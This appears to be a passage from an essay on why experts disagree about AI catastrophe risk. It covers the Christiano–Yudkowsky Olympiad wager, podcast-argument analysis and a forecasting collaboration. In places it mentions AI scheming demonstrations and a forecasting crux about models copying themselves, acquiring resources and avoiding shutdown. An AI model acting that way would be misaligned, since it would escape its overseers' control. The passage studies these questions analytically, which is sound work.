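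The stake was credibility instead of money. If the event happened, Yudkowsky's forecast would have given it twice the probability that Christiano's did, so the odds in his favour should double:

$$\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 2 \qquad\qquad \frac{1-0.08}{1-0.16} \approx 1.1$$

Christiano and Yudkowsky both thought a gold medal was unlikely. If there was no medal, the odds would shift toward Christiano's forecast by a factor of only about 1.1. Someone who began by trusting the two men equally would put 67% on Yudkowsky's forecast after a gold medal, or 52% on Christiano's without one.

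In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a system that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI's statement that its model worked under the same rules as the students, in two four-and-a-half-hour sessions without tools or internet access. Traders on the Manifold market had argued for months about whether a model built later could qualify by solving an older exam, until Christiano said he would judge only by the 2025 contest. He later confirmed that the event had happened, and the market resolved in Yudkowsky's favour.

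Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's systems both failed problem six, the hardest problem, a combinatorics puzzle that 569 of the 630 students also failed, according to TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025).

Christiano had said in advance how a gold medal would change his mind. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. By his own standards, the outcome was evidence that transformative AI would arrive sooner and that takeoff would be fast. The episode also showed that someone who expected gradual progress could make a prediction and accept that it had failed.

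However, the wager tested only part of the difference between the two views of the future. Christiano noted that theorem proving had hardly any trend to extrapolate and had received little money. A surprise there did not show that crowded and expensive fields would also move in jumps. One commenter pointed out, and Christiano partly agreed, that several machine-learning researchers would probably have given more than 16%, so the result favoured Yudkowsky over Christiano but not over the field.

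Luck also mattered, because the same systems could have earned a different medal on a slightly different exam. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) judged that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved.

The wager's terms also did not distinguish a general system from a narrow one. In 2022, a former medallist who had helped judge another contest warned that a program built for certain types of problem might have won gold on the 2015 exam with little wider ability. OpenAI said its model was not made for the Olympiad and used general-purpose methods, which makes the result more relevant to AGI than the wager required.

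Above all, the contest did not depend on an AI's goals, so neither a win nor a loss for Yudkowsky would have changed the evidence for step 3 of the argument for catastrophe, that the machine's goals differ from ours.

Fourteen months after both systems failed problem six, OpenAI had a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. This can be cited as evidence of a sudden jump, because the interval was so short, or of gradual progress, because of all the models in between. The Olympiad wager avoided this dispute because it specified a medal to be won by a set date.

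### How definitions protect claims

The simplest way to protect a claim from falsification is to define a term so that the claim must be true. If a superintelligence is by definition a better strategist than anyone who opposes it, people can't outwit it. Yampolskiy's proof that nobody can predict a superintelligence works similarly. An optimist can do the same by defining a fully autonomous agent as one that behaves well without supervision. Such statements become informative only when someone describes a machine by what tests can measure and then asks whether it would outwit people or behave well unsupervised.

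If a claim's threshold keeps moving, the claim can never be tested. This happens with "real intelligence" and "gradual" when nobody has said how much is enough, and with the changing criteria in the dispute over whether AGI has arrived. The remedy is to write down a number and a date, as Christiano did.

Readers can easily miss that a single word combines several properties. "Before" means both that an AI cannot kill everyone and that it cannot resist correction, and some uses of "AGI" combine wide ability with having goals of one's own. If only some of these properties have appeared, supporters of the case for catastrophe can point to those while critics point to the ones still missing. Testing each property separately would show them which ones they disagree about.

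People are also sometimes right to exclude a kind of evidence in advance, but they should be able to say why it is unreliable and what evidence they would trust instead. Yudkowsky and Soares have explained why a chatbot's friendly words are poor evidence of safety, but they still need to say what behaviour in a present-day system would make them less worried. People who dismiss every laboratory demonstration of scheming as artificial likewise need to say what would make them more worried.

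## How much of the disagreement is about definitions

If people disagreed about AI risk mainly because they used words differently, agreeing on definitions would settle most of the dispute. Two studies give some idea of how much it would settle. In one, researchers looked for the sources of disagreement in people's public statements. In the other, researchers gave both sides the same written definitions and recorded how far apart their forecasts remained.

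### Arguments from a podcast

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what guests said about AI in interviews on the Lex Fridman Podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. Two models did each step separately, and a third compared their work and made the final decision.

The models reduced each guest's case to a conclusion and the premises behind it, including premises the guest had left unstated. They sorted the premises into five types:

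- Factual: nobody has ever kept a complex program free of bugs indefinitely.
- Forecast: AI systems will go on improving and eventually modify themselves.
- Causal: if several groups build AI and one system goes rogue, the good systems can be used against it.
- Evaluative: inequality is a serious harm.
- Definitional: true connection means being deeply seen and understood.

The models then paired the optimistic arguments about existential risk with the pessimistic ones, which gave 9,182 pairs. They classified 7,526 pairs as disagreements because one person could not consistently hold both conclusions. Within each pair, they searched for the claims that conflicted. A conflict was a "root" if it did not depend on another conflict.

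| Type | Share of root disagreements | Share of premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitional | 4.0% | 5.5% |

The right-hand column shows the disagreements we would expect if people disputed each type of premise in proportion to how often they used it. Forecasts caused more than twice as many disagreements as expected, and present facts caused about half as many. Definitions caused slightly fewer than expected, though this difference could be chance.

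The study is smaller than the number of pairs suggests, because the pairs come from only 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, each of which appears in dozens of pairs. Koçak and colleagues account for this repetition in their margins of error. Within those margins, the true figure for definitions could be from about 4 percentage points below the expected share to 1.5 points above it.

### One word in two senses

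The 4% can include only the differences in meaning that the models detected. About 40% of the definitional premises were unstated, so the models had to infer them. Suppose one guest says AGI will arrive by 2030, meaning a good chatbot, and another says it is fifty years away, meaning a machine that can do everything a person can. If neither explains what they mean, the models could easily record this as a disagreement about forecasts. An interviewer could ask both guests what they meant, but the models had only the transcripts.

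In the models' analysis, LeCun and Yampolskiy had three root disagreements, none of them about definitions. One was about forecasts. LeCun claimed that superintelligence will emerge gradually, and Yampolskiy claimed that AI systems will keep improving, modify themselves and interact with malicious people. Both claims could be true. Their conclusions are also less opposed than they look. LeCun thought the risks were manageable, while Yampolskiy thought nobody could guarantee safety permanently, but an airline can manage the risk of crashes without guaranteeing that none will ever happen. The two men still disagree about more than this, since Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could be final, but some of their recorded disagreement seems to come from different standards of control.

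Causal arguments can also depend on definitions. Four speakers argued that genuine intelligence involves weighing many goals, so a truly superintelligent machine would not pursue one goal to the point of catastrophe. The study classifies this as a causal mechanism, but the argument resembles Müller and Cannon's about the paperclip machine and depends partly on what counts as genuine intelligence.

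In a comparison of Yudkowsky with the investor Marc Andreessen, the models did find a disagreement about definitions, over whether a claim that makes no testable predictions is science or mere speculation. They classified it as a consequence of a factual disagreement about whether the case for catastrophe makes any such predictions, so it is not listed among the roots. That is sensible, since the definition of science would hardly matter if the two men agreed that the case was testable. But as a result, much of the old argument about falsifiability may appear in the table as a disagreement about facts.

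The labels are somewhat uncertain. When the models found the same clash about existential risk, they agreed on its type about 85% of the time. They disagreed the other 15% of the time, a rate nearly four times the share of disagreements labeled definitional. Two doctoral students checked the arguments that the models extracted from thirty summaries and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation, but this check did not cover the labels on the disagreements.

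It is possible to work out how much hidden confusion there would have to be. If a fraction $f$ of the causal and forecast disagreements were really differences in meaning, the definitional share would be

$$4.0\% + f \times 65.9\%$$

If $f$ is one tenth, definitions would account for about 11% of root disagreements. If $f$ is one third, they would account for 26%, almost as many as the remaining causal disagreements (27%). A third seems like a lot for the models to have missed, but nobody has measured $f$.

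The recordings also cover eight years, so the models sometimes compared a guest from 2019 with one from 2026. Those guests may disagree about "AI in the next decade" because they had different decades and very different systems in mind.

### AI companions, for comparison

Koçak and colleagues also studied arguments about AI and human relationships, where definitions seemed to matter more. Differences over definitions made up 10.4% of root disagreements, compared with an expected 4.1%. This is plausible, because people arguing about whether a chatbot can be a friend soon have to define "friend". But the difference was not statistically significant, and the result is based on only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions.

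The two sides also seemed to talk past each other about relationships. Only 26% of the opposed pairs on that topic contradicted each other, compared with 82% for existential risk. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, argued that AI can reduce loneliness and said that 80% of conversations made users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute such figures, but he valued real human contact more.

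The models labelled every disagreement between Kuyda and Huberman as evaluative. But Kuyda's argument included a definition of true connection that Huberman might well reject, so even here it is hard to separate a disagreement about definitions from one about values.

### Two camps with the same definitions

The Forecasting Research Institute avoided much of the problem of hidden meanings in a project it ran in April and May 2023. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The journal *Risk Analysis* published a paper on the project in 2025.

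All participants forecast the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The median forecast was initially 25% among concerned participants and 0.10% among sceptics. Eight weeks later, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Six concerned participants had lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to new attention to AI risk from governments and the public, not to the sceptics' arguments.

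Misunderstanding does not explain the gap well either. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's best arguments in much the same way the other side did.

The two camps even agreed on something close to step 1 of the argument for catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of economists. The median probability given for powerful AI by 2100 was 88% among concerned participants and 90% among sceptics.

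The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected that robots would improve slowly and that some important tasks would still need people. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

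### The search for a crux

Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts of catastrophe. The best crux for bringing the camps' forecasts closer together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

Even this would not help much. Take a sceptic who gave catastrophe a 0.2% chance and a concerned participant who gave it 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR found these abilities, the gap would grow to about 30.3 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all. If it did not, the gap would shrink to 19.2. Combining the pair's forecasts gives about a 22% chance that METR would find them, so the expected gap is

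$$0.22 \times 30.3 + 0.78 \times 19.2 \approx 21.6$$

That is only about one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic measure, which puts the reduction at about 5%.

Vague wording spoiled some of the questions. Both groups thought it important whether AI systems with different goals would seek power in similar ways, but a question about published demonstrations of this would not have changed either group's median forecast. One participant said the answer depended so much on what counted, and who was judging, that the forecast was "essentially meaningless". Even when people agree on the wording, they may interpret it differently. Asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic may imagine a harmless technicality. The Forecasting Research Institute still wants to find out what effect better questions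 and definitions would have.

Other questions, such as whether American economic growth would average 4% a year, were clear but made little difference. For each camp, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. A definition of AGI would not settle this disagreement, because it is about whom to trust.

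### Broader outcomes and longer periods

The camps appeared to disagree less when the organisers asked about a wider range of harms. The "bad outcomes" below include extinction, the loss of half the population and average self-reported well-being falling under 4 out of 10.

| Outcome caused by AI | Concerned median | Sceptic median | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 20 | 167 |
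| Death of over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 31 | 32 |
| Any of the bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27 | 4.6 |
| Any of the bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.3 |

Broadening the outcome reduces the ratio between the forecasts, but the gap in percentage points by 2100 is larger than it was for existential catastrophe. The gap becomes smaller only over a thousand years, because the sceptics expected much of the same trouble, but later.

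In ordinary conversation, "AI risk" can refer to any row of this table. Someone who calls the risk low may be thinking only of extinction this century, and still believe there is a 30% chance of something terrible in the next thousand years. Vague words can also hide disagreement. One sceptic considered 1% a high risk, so that person and someone who expected a 25% chance of extinction could both call the danger serious. Specifying the outcome clears up this confusion, but the gap between the 20% and 0.12% estimates remains.

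### How much is left for definitions to explain

Koçak and colleagues cite the collaboration as support for their finding that causes and forecasts matter more than values. It supports their finding about definitions less strongly, because the organisers had removed many differences in meaning before anyone made a forecast. The project shows that a very large disagreement can persist without confusion over meaning, but not how much confusion there would have been if the organisers had not done this.

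Neither group represents the whole field. Podcast guests tend to be well known and articulate. The collaboration's organisers chose participants for their strong disagreement, and found many of the concerned participants through Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. People with moderate or unsettled views, who might be more easily misled by an ambiguous term, are mostly missing. The forecasts also date from spring 2023, when GPT-4 was new.

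Even so, it is hard to argue that the debate about catastrophe is mainly about definitions. The collaboration's participants disagreed about whether AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. These questions concern steps 3 to 5 of the argument. Definitions are much more likely to explain disputes about step 1, where changing a survey's wording could move the expected date by decades.

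Researchers could measure the effect of definitions by asking people for forecasts before and after they agree on what the terms mean. If the disagreement were mostly about definitions, most of the gap between their forecasts would disappear in the second round.
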